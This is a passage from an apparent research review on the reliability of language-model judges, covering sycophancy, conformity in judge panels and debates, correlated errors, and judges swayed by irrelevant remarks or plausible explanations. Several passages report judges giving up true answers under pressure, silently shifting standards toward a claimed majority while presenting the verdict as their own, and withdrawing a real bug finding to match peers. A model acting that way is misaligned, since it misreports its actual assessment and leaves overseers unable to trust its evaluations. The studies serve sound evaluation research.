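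The measure of persuasion compares the truth of the model's final answer with that of its original answer and of the challenge. The comparison matters because a model that gives way may be correcting a mistake, replacing a false answer with a true one. The only kind of yielding that would make a judge unreliable is giving up a true answer for a false one.

If the prediction holds, someone who disputes a judge's verdict should get a fairer assessment by starting a new comparison than by arguing in the same conversation. But a difference between the two versions wouldn't prove that sycophancy caused it. The side-by-side prompt also shows the model both answers at once, which may make them easier to compare, and a model that favours its own writing would keep its original answer because of that bias.

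### When the verdict stays but the reasoning moves

A judge can give in to pressure in its reasoning and still return the right verdict. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures changes in reasoning and in answers separately in multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. The researchers record a model's reasoning and answer, then send a message that pushes a particular wrong answer. Answer sycophancy means that the final answer changes to the one in the message, while reasoning sycophancy means that the chain of thought shows signs of giving in to social pressure, whether or not the answer changes. The researchers use reasoning sycophancy as their main measure because it also catches cases that can't be seen from the final answer.

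Signs of giving in are open to interpretation, so they are harder to measure than a changed answer, which anyone can check. Other models assign the labels, and the two main judges disagreed on at least one label in 23.2% of single-message cases and 19.8% of longer conversations. A third model then broke the tie.

Wang and colleagues describe something similar in DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B when a majority supposedly favours the wrong answer. The models first evaluate the answers independently. When their evaluation conflicts with the majority, they gradually adjust their standards until the popular answer meets them, but still present the result as their own judgement. A reader who saw only the final explanation might find it convincing, so asking a judge to justify its verdict is a weak safeguard against claimed majorities, even if writing an explanation helps some judges to resist them.

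### Preferences that a judge should follow

Some stated preferences belong in a judge's prompt. A user who asks for short answers is setting a criterion, and a judge that marks down a long answer is applying it correctly. A user who writes "I prefer answer B" is supplying a verdict, and whether the judge should follow it depends on the question. The remark is the best evidence available if the task is to predict which of two poems this user will like, but it is irrelevant if the task is to decide whether 3.8 is larger than 3.11.

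## Conformity among several model judges

Developers often give the same case to several model judges, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends partly on whether the judges see each other's verdicts.

| Arrangement | What each judge sees | How the verdict comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Only the case | The judges vote separately, and a rule such as a majority or an average combines the votes |
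| Jury | The case and the other judges' messages | The judges discuss the case and try to agree |
| Debate | The case and other models' answers and arguments | The models revise their answers over several rounds, then vote or leave the verdict to a separate judge |

Researchers use these names loosely. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to replace a single large judge with several smaller ones. Its jury is a panel in this sense, because the three judges never see each other's scores. The "LLM Jury" in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) is also a panel.

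A judge conforms when it shifts its verdict towards those it has seen from other judges. Judges can also agree without conforming, since two models with similar training may make the same mistake before either has seen the other's verdict. A judge may also change its verdict because a peer has pointed out something it can check, such as a line of code that divides by zero. That change is justified whether or not the peer's remark comes with a verdict. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to collect verdicts before the judges have any contact, then show each judge only its peers' verdicts, and then add the peers' arguments.

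### What independent votes would add

Suppose that five judges choose between two verdicts, that each is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84.$$

Nine such judges would reach 90%. This illustrates the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half of the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right.

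By the same arithmetic, a vote can worsen the effect of a shared bias when the judges are usually wrong. In the rerun of CALM, adding an invented citation to the better answer cut the median accuracy of five 2026 language models to 31%. Five independent judges, each with that accuracy, would produce a correct majority only 18% of the time.

Real judges don't err independently. Let each of $n$ judges have an error indicator, equal to 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of indicators have correlation $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

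$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

An average over $m$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges with $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to $9/5 = 1.8$ independent ones. Adding more judges barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

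The formula assumes that all judges have the same error rate, that every pair is equally correlated and that all votes count equally. It also describes the precision of an average, which is not the same as the accuracy of a majority. Consider two panels of nine judges, each judge right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 in both panels:

- In one panel, the judges all give the same verdict on half of the cases, and that verdict is right 70% of the time. On the other half they vote independently. The majority is right in 80% of all cases.
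- In the other panel, every judge is right on the easiest 54% of cases. On the remaining 46%, each is right only 35% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right in 62% of all cases, which is worse than a single judge.

Both panels have 1.8 effective votes, so their votes contain less evidence than the same number of independent votes would. Only a test on cases with known answers can show whether the majority improves on one judge.

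### How often real judges make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on four tasks. In three of them, the judges decide how two statements are related, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority of 100 human labels counts as the right answer. The fourth, RewardBench, consists of pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. The last column shows the estimated result of majority voting if the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

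| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If they had voted independently, fewer than one such item would be expected. Ambiguous items, on which disagreeing with a narrow human majority is hardly a mistake, aren't the main cause, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the average correlation among them from 0.39 to 0.46.

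The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli identified that judge using the correct answers, which a developer choosing a judge in advance wouldn't have. The same problem affects *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where the median score of several judges didn't clearly beat the most accurate of them on any of the seven datasets. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt outperformed every member, even though it had only about 2.6 effective votes.

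Judges from different companies can still share many errors. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but in Kohli's panel the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some of that excess must come from wrong options that are more plausible than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they differed in developer and size.

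Kim and colleagues show that a model judge relying on its own answer marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself.

Newer judges also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Five small open models, each with two prompts, were worth 3.5 to 3.75 independent votes but were right only 63% of the time. More independent judges improve a panel only if they are accurate enough. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open models was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the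 three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

Counting correlated votes as separate observations also distorts comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs, each with ten votes. In up to 28% of the samples, one system looked significantly better when all 1,000 votes counted separately, but not when each pair counted once.

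In 2024, Verga and colleagues had a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 grade answers to factual questions. They compared the grades with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On one question set, the panel scored 0.76 and GPT-4 scored 0.63, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much. But each of the three small models also beat GPT-4 on its own, scoring 0.73 to 0.75. Most of the panel's advantage therefore came from using models that graded that task better than GPT-4, and pooling them added little. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.73.

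### How often models give up a right answer

None of the judges discussed so far had seen another judge's verdict. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, to measure how seeing others' answers affects a model's own. The model first answers alone. In a separate run, it answers after six scripted peers have all given the same answer, which is wrong in one version and right in another. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they answer questions rather than judge answers.

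| Model | Right answers abandoned when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2 72B | 29% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 29% |

GPT-4o abandoned 24% of its right answers.

Deferring to six peers can be rational. If a model is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and six independent peers with the same accuracy all contradict it, the odds that the peers are right are $(0.7/0.3)^5$, or about 69 to 1. If the six are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one peer and the odds are even. Six matching answers usually don't give the model enough information to determine whether the peers are independent or copies.

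The gap between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone. Qwen2 7B simply followed its peers. Qwen2 72B corrected errors about twice as often as it abandoned right answers, so its final answers must have depended on something besides the peers' answers, perhaps its own confidence.

Llama 3 70B also conformed more after more rounds in which its peers had been right. When the peers then all gave a wrong answer, it abandoned 34% of its right answers after one such round and 44% after five.

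Weng and colleagues' evidence on the size of the majority comes mainly from the reverse situation, in which the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. When all six peers followed this pattern, Llama 3 70B missed 70% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. When only three did, it missed 33%. Qwen2 72B didn't follow this trend, as its error rate rose from 30% to 40% when one of the six peers departed from the pattern. Weng and colleagues count errors in this situation as conformity, but a model that rejects its peers' correct answer because they were wrong before is showing distrust.

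Debates with live peers give similar rates. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports debates on four question sets between agents based on Qwen3-8B. In ordinary debates, a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 23 to 51% of cases, and a wrong minority adopted a correct majority's answer in 65 to 79%. Training the agents in whom to refer to and how to respond lowered the first range to 13 to 18% and raised the second to 83 to 95%.

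The closest test with judges is in *SLMJury* (2026), where three copies of Qwen3-4B judged answers and then criticised each other's verdicts. When their first verdicts differed, the correct judge changed its verdict after the others criticised it in 35 to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell from 87.8% for one judge to 87.0% after debate. Panels that included weaker models reached at most 84.5%.

### Unanimity without better verdicts

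A minority that joins the majority doesn't change the result of a vote. Debate can improve a majority verdict only if a minority persuades others, and this seems rare.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven judges from seven companies decide whether 600 computer programs were correct. A full set of tests determined the correct answers. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three later rounds, they saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning, in random order and without names. Shu followed the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

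After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts had risen from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy had gone from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds it was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any. (These programs were easier than the rest, because unreadable verdicts were most common on the contested ones.)

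Of the changed verdicts, 96% moved towards the majority. This alone doesn't show conformity, because with two possible verdicts, a dissenter that changes its verdict for any reason joins the majority. Shu therefore reran the first round under other conditions, with 280 programs that were usable in all of them.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Blind first vote, for comparison | 43% |
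| Only a request to take a second careful look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
| The real verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

Most of the convergence thus occurs without peer influence, since judges that reconsider a case tend to settle on the same verdict. Seeing their peers' real verdicts raised the unanimity rate by about 6 points, and seeing the reasoning as well added another 4.

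Shu also argues that random verdicts influence judges, since 89.5% of the changes in that condition matched the majority verdict shown. This is weak evidence. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority shown was "correct" in about 99% of cases without a tie. If judges tend to pass more programs on a second look anyway, most of their changes would match that majority even if it had no influence on them.

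*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) suggests that repeated text alone can also produce conformity, even without peers. A wrong answer repeated in the prompt without a speaker swayed the model in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it.

Still, some judges do defer to the majority. In one of Shu's cases, a judge found a real bug but then withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Such a judge may not have changed its underlying view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so a count of models that switched mixes those that were persuaded with those that only went along.

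Accuracy often stays flat in debates on other tasks too. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reports the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds on seven tasks. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences and so the closest to judging, accuracy went from 46.1% to 45.6%. It fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and rose by one point on common-sense questions.

### Who speaks first

In Shu's debates, all judges revise at once. When models speak in turn, only the first gives an answer that no peer has influenced. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effects of speaking in turn in groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They tested ten such pairings on about 800 multiple-choice questions, with four rounds of debate.

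| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the stronger model's answer prevailed | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy of the final majority | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row covers questions on which the two models had disagreed when answering alone and the group ended with one of their two answers. The columns differ in more than speaking order. A model that speaks last faces two copies of the same weaker model, which often agree with each other, so part of its disadvantage may come from being outnumbered from the start.

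When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its win rate in disagreements by about 10 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Both speaking orders beat the stronger model alone, which was right 62.3% of the time. But the model alone answered only once, and a fair comparison would have given it several attempts too.

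The first speaker's advantage doesn't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Opening statements leaned towards the side that spoke first, but by the closing remarks the order made little difference. The agents' political roles may have kept them from yielding to one another.

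### When discussion helps

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite estimated the number of disks in a jar from 14 photographs, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. The agreed number was closer to the truth than the average of their three initial estimates, with a mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) of 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average. Seeing the others' numbers without discussion also helped, but less than discussion did.

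The three models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which human reviewers had rejected. The group's rating again predicted the human decision better than the average of the separate ratings.

Giving the models a second look can't easily explain these gains, because groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from the same procedure. The models needed different views to exchange. Estimates also leave more room for improvement than yes-or-no verdicts, since a group can settle on a number that no member proposed. But averaging is a modest standard to beat, and Gemini's separate estimates were more accurate than the mixed group's for the jars, as Claude's were for the papers. Discussion is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best at the task.

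Judges can lose what they gained from an argument when they talk to each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one person and two model judges listened to a debate and then deliberated. One model judge started from well-grounded beliefs and the other from mistaken ones. The debate raised the accuracy of the well-grounded model judges from 84% to 99%, but after deliberation their accuracy was not measurably different from where it started. People with well-grounded beliefs kept improving, from 65% before the debate to 67% after it and 70% after deliberation. However, these percentages fit a group of 57 people, so the whole improvement amounts to three people. Style can also sway the judge of a debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that model judges favoured longer arguments even when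 they were worse.

### When hiding the votes is enough

Hiding all votes until every judge has voted prevents conformity. This is enough when the judges make different mistakes. It also preserves disagreement, which is a useful sign that the majority may be wrong. In Shu's blind round, the majority was right on 65% of the programs where the judges split four to three and on 86% of the others. A team could run more tests on the close cases or send them to a person.

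Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of a partial set of tests. With seven judges, one vote can change the majority only when the split is four to three. Before the debate, the replacement corrected the verdict on two of the 291 programs. After one round of debate it corrected none, because hardly any close splits were left. Most of the disagreement disappears even when judges reconsider privately, so the team needs to record the first verdicts before asking for any revision.

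A model that reviews a finished debate can struggle to tell when the majority is wrong. Shu cites a result from *Minority Sentinel* (2026), in which a model read the whole debate and could overrule the majority. Only 43% of its reversals were correct, compared with 81% for a more cautious system trained for the purpose.

Hiding the judges' votes from one another doesn't prevent mistakes that they share. Kohli's nine judges never saw each other's votes, yet 9% of their unanimous verdicts on MNLI were wrong. The three judges in the study of inpatient diagnosis scored blind and agreed closely, but they were consistently stricter than the human experts, and averaging their scores couldn't remove the difference.

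Judges that have no contact with each other can still make correlated errors if a cue in the material they all read, such as a claimed majority or an invented citation, pushes them in the same direction. Discussion between the judges may not correct these errors. In one debate in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a judge adopted a misleading bandwagon statement from the prompt in its own judgement.

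Changing a panel's members can help where secrecy can't. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had only about two effective votes. Starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two strong but redundant members with judges that ranked only 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy. This made the panels' errors more varied and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

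Majority voting can be the wrong rule when judges are looking for errors, because it discards real errors that only one judge finds. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for errors in chains of reasoning. When a majority had to flag the same step, the panels missed 37 to 62% of the errors, because judges often found different ones. Pooling everything that any judge found captured most of the benefit of having several judges, and deliberation did better than pooling in only four of six panels.

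## Irrelevant details and detailed answers that hide errors

Researchers use the word distraction for two effects. In one, a remark unrelated to the answers, such as a note that an assistant loves pasta, changes the judge's verdict. In the other, an answer contains so much plausible detail that the judge accepts it despite an error. CoBBLEr and CALM test remarks outside the answer, while *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines distraction as irrelevant information inside it, which may impress the judge. The difference matters for training because the model being trained can fill its answers with detail but can't add notes to the judge's prompt.

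### Remarks about oranges and pasta

Shi and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems and found that language models then solved fewer of them. In CoBBLEr, Koo and colleagues adapted this set-up for judges. They wrote, for example, that one of the two systems being compared likes to eat oranges and apples, and counted how often the judge chose that system's answer.

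OpenAssistant chose it 82% of the time, Alpaca 81% and Vicuna 78%, compared with 35% for human raters. Eight of the 16 judges exceeded the benchmark's threshold of 25%, but InstructGPT's 54% and MPT's 52% are close to the 50% expected of an ideal judge.

Very low scores don't show robustness. Mistral chose the named answer 54% of the time when a majority supposedly preferred it, but only 2% of the time when the note was about food, so it probably avoided that answer or returned few usable verdicts.

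CALM uses a longer remark about pasta, French macarons and matcha ice cream. The six judges that Ye and colleagues tested kept 71 to 88% of their verdicts when the remark was included, compared with 86 to 93% when the same prompt was repeated. These figures probably overstate the effect, because when Lukassen and colleagues reran the test, two of the same judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, kept 92% and 90% of their verdicts.

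### Which answer suffers

In 2025, Wang and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence to the correct answer in one condition and to the wrong answer in another. The table shows the mean accuracy of their five models on preference pairs.

| Pairs | No remark | Remark on the correct answer | Remark on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 75% | 57% | 84% |
| Orca-DPO | 75% | 66% | 80% |
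| Py-DPO | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Truthy-DPO | 63% | 57% | 67% |

On average, the models were less likely to choose an answer when the remark was added to it. On factual questions with ten options, the remark changed mean accuracy by at most 3 points in any subject, wherever it was placed.

Part of the effect on the preference pairs may come from the order of the answers. On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-V3 scored 40% when the remark was attached to the correct answer and 90% when it was attached to the wrong one. In a separate test without the remark, it scored 39% when the correct answer came first and 93% when it came second. DeepSeek-R1's results were also similar across the two tests. If the position of the correct answer changed along with the remark, these figures are weak evidence of distraction. But order can't explain the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Both did better when the correct answer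 came first, yet they lost 24 and 20 points when the remark was attached to it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist distraction better. On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-V3 lost 30 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 12 (their text gives 18, which is the average for all five models). Llama 3.3 lost 20 points, while R1-70B, which derives from it, lost 4. But reasoning about an irrelevant remark can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In one question about where a pear was, the prompt included the sentence "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". The reasoning model tried to interpret the hiking trip and then chose the wrong answer.

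Telling Llama 3.3 to keep asking whether a detail helps to answer the question made almost no difference on Truthy-DPO, but giving it five worked examples did much more. Without the examples, its accuracy was 45% with the irrelevant remark on the correct answer and 73% with it on the wrong one. With them, it was 59% and 58%, close to the 62% it scored without a remark. A judge that ignores the remark should produce this pattern, which only a test with the remark on each answer in turn can reveal. On chemistry questions with the remark on a wrong option, however, the examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 17 points.

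An irrelevant remark can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, in which Wang and colleagues trained a small model to resist claims that most people favour an answer, includes a law question about whether a toxicologist may testify. The wrong option ended with a note that "the person" practises karate. Before training, the model answered correctly without the note and wrongly with it. After training, the note no longer misled it, although it had trained on a different kind of cue. This is one example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

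### Does it matter what the remark says?

Lukassen and colleagues compared the food remark with their neutral note, which calls the assistant a software engineer. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each one changed, beyond the number expected to change by chance.

| Judge | Food remark | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
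| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 2 |

For most judges, the food remark has little or no effect beyond that of a neutral note. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception and the only judge in the table that meets the threshold for a bias. Its intervals, 5 to 10 for the food remark and 0 to 3 for the neutral note, don't overlap. But the food remark is also longer, so its content may not be the reason for the difference.

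The typed decision models changed 1% to 6% of their verdicts because of the food remark and 2% to 5% because of the neutral note. They also seemed to penalize an assistant slightly for being named. Both kinds of note lowered the median probability of the named assistant's answer by 0.02, and the food remark did so whether that answer was the better or the worse one.

The food remark also tended to sway different judges on different items. Across pairs of typed decision models, the correlation in which items were affected was only 0.11 for the food remark, compared with 0.57 for an emotional tone. No particular group of questions seems to make judges vulnerable to remarks about food. Developers who use a current judge can probably treat such remarks as a minor problem, except with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

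### Broken reasoning that reaches the right result

An error inside the answer is more serious. CALM's fallacy-oversight test checks whether a judge detects bad reasoning when the final result is correct. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better of two answers so that its reasoning made no sense but its result stayed the same, which makes the other answer better.

Because a change is the right reaction here, Lukassen and colleagues measure the bias as the share of verdicts that stay the same, minus the share that change by chance:

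$$E = \mathrm{RR} - (1 - \mathrm{CR}) = \mathrm{RR} + \mathrm{CR} - 1.$$

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 38% of its verdicts and changed 3% on identical prompts, so it missed the flaw in 35 of 100 cases. GPT-4o missed it in 1 of 100. The five language models from 2026 missed it in between 2 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 10 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 100 cases, and the typed decision models in between 1 and 12.

These low rates are weak evidence of how well judges catch subtle errors, because the broken reasoning is close to nonsense. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible. One answer calculates the price of a magazine by dividing by "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale". A judge that catches this might still overlook one wrong step in an otherwise sound proof. Judges may also have missed some errors because their instructions in CALM include considering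 creativity.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

A more realistic danger is a wrong answer with an explanation that sounds right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* with 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and rated the proposed answer on a four-step scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there.

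The main set has 180 questions, with 96 wrong and 84 right answers. GPT-5.4 mini produced the answers and the explanations, which were each 80 to 100 words long. Some explanations were plain justifications written afterwards, and others were the reasoning the model gave while answering. Explanations in a third group each used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement. The image, question and answer stayed the same across all three kinds of explanation.

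The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation. They rejected 29.7% with a plain justification, 28.6% with the original reasoning and 29.9% with a persuasive text, so deliberate persuasion was no more effective than an ordinary explanation. The judges even accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation came with them.

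The table shows the effect of a plain justification on some of the judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: without → with | Right answers rejected: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42% → 10% | 19% → 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47% → 22% | 29% → 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% → 27% | 10% → 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% → 39% | 23% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 68% | 10% → 11% |
| Mean of 14 judges | 42% → 30% | 23% → 13% |

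Open models reacted most to the explanations. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with each of the three kinds of explanation, although Luna accepted more wrong answers on a second dataset.

The judges answered only 52% of these questions correctly on average, and a judge that can't read a chart may reasonably give some weight to an explanation. But the effect also appeared on 70 easy questions, of which the judges answered 93% correctly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers to these questions when the answers came with no explanation, and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet persuasive explanations lowered its rejection rate by 6 percentage points.

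Cai and colleagues set the judges' reasoning to the lowest level each provider offers. In a separate test, they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. The effect was larger when the answer and the explanation formed a single text, as they do in most real answers.

### A lower bar or a weaker eye?

The last column of the table shows that explanations also made judges reject fewer right answers. Judges may accept more wrong answers because they have become more lenient towards every answer, or because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes between these two causes. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how correct an answer looks and accepts the answer if that impression exceeds a threshold.

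Let CRR be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and IRR the share of right answers that it rejects. With $z$ for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the judge's ability to discriminate, $d'$, and the height of its bar, $c$, are

$$d' = z(\mathrm{CRR}) - z(\mathrm{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\mathrm{CRR}) + z(\mathrm{IRR})\,].$$

For Gemma 3 12B, the rates in the table give $d' = 0.49$ and $c = -0.32$ without an explanation, and $d' = 0.47$ and $c = -1.01$ with one. The explanation barely changed how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it made the judge much more willing to accept answers as correct.

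The averages show the same pattern. The three kinds of explanation lowered $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45, while $d'$ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. Explanations therefore made judges more willing to accept any answer, including wrong ones, but didn't hide errors in the strict sense of making wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

Such a shift barely changes overall accuracy, because the extra right answers a judge accepts offset the extra wrong ones. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, while the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 13 points.

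A lower bar inflates a model's score when the judge decides which answers count as correct. It matters less when the judge only ranks answers that all come with explanations, because equal leniency leaves their order unchanged. If only some answers have explanations, those answers gain an unfair advantage.

A stricter instruction should help if persuasive explanations make judges too willing to accept answers. Cai and colleagues tested several one-line instructions on ten judges that read such explanations. Telling a judge to be conservative in accepting answers raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling it to work out its own answer first raised it by 13%. The results varied a lot between judges. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

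### Is it the detail or the length?

Two controls run by Cai and colleagues make it unlikely that the judges favoured answers with explanations simply because they were longer. In one, the explanation was a generic text about salient features and contextual clues that supported no particular answer. It made judges slightly stricter, raising $c$ by 0.08. In the other, the original explanations were shuffled among questions from the same field, which left their average length unchanged. All 14 judges became stricter, and $c$ rose by 0.95 on average. However, the mismatch between the shuffled reasoning and the question gives the judge a reason to reject the answer, so it isn't neutral filler.

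One of the 41 persuasion techniques packs in as much information as possible. Since every text had the same word limit, its effect shows roughly what more detail does at a fixed length. When the writer of the text could see the image, this technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 14.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the average technique and 15.2 for threats, the technique with the most rhetoric. Extra density seems to add little to what any coherent explanation achieves.

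These explanations don't isolate the effect of correct but unneeded detail. An explanation that supports a wrong answer usually has to contain a misreading of the image or a false conclusion, so some of its details are wrong too. By contrast, an answer about a drug could give the wrong dose but correctly describe the drug's history, chemistry and brand names.

A test of this case needs four versions of each answer, all with the same number of words. Two contain the error and two don't. In each pair, one version has correct additional facts, and the other has filler that repeats what the answer already says. Tripathi and colleagues make a similar distinction between adding a distracting feature to one fixed answer and adding it to answers of varying quality. With $s$ for the mean score, the amount by which detail hides the error is

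$$M = (s_{\text{right, filler}} - s_{\text{wrong, filler}}) - (s_{\text{right, detail}} - s_{\text{wrong, detail}}).$$

Suppose that, with filler, the right version scores 7 and the wrong one 4. If detail raises these scores to 8 and 5, the error still lowers the score by 3 points and $M$ is 0. The judge favors detail but penalizes the error as much as before. If detail raises the scores to 8 and 7, the error lowers the score by only 1 point and $M$ is 2, so the detail hides most of the error's effect.

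Equal length is important because judges react to length itself. The language models of 2026 mark down padded answers, so comparing a short answer with a detailed one would mix a penalty for length with any benefit from detail. In the four-version design, a penalty for filler lowers the scores of the right and wrong versions equally and cancels out. Right answers also need to score well below the maximum before detail is added. Otherwise, detail can raise only the wrong answers' scores, and $M$ is positive even if the judge notices every error.

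The test is simpler for a judge that compares two answers. The tester shows the judge the right and wrong versions, first with filler and then with detail, and checks whether the judge picks the right one less often when the versions have detail.

Two other results suggest that judges can favour a bad answer because it is more elaborate or informative. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test of the typed decision model Jev in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). Jev's accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the rejected answer was more elaborately written, although it didn't prefer the longer of two answers. Cai and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues (2026), who found that judges that read images preferred more informative answers even when these contradicted the picture. Developers partly ask for this kind of preference, since CALM's instruction names depth and level of detail as criteria. It becomes a mistake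 when a judge gives the extra information more weight than an error that matters more to the reader, such as the wrong dose.

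## Emotional tone and empathy

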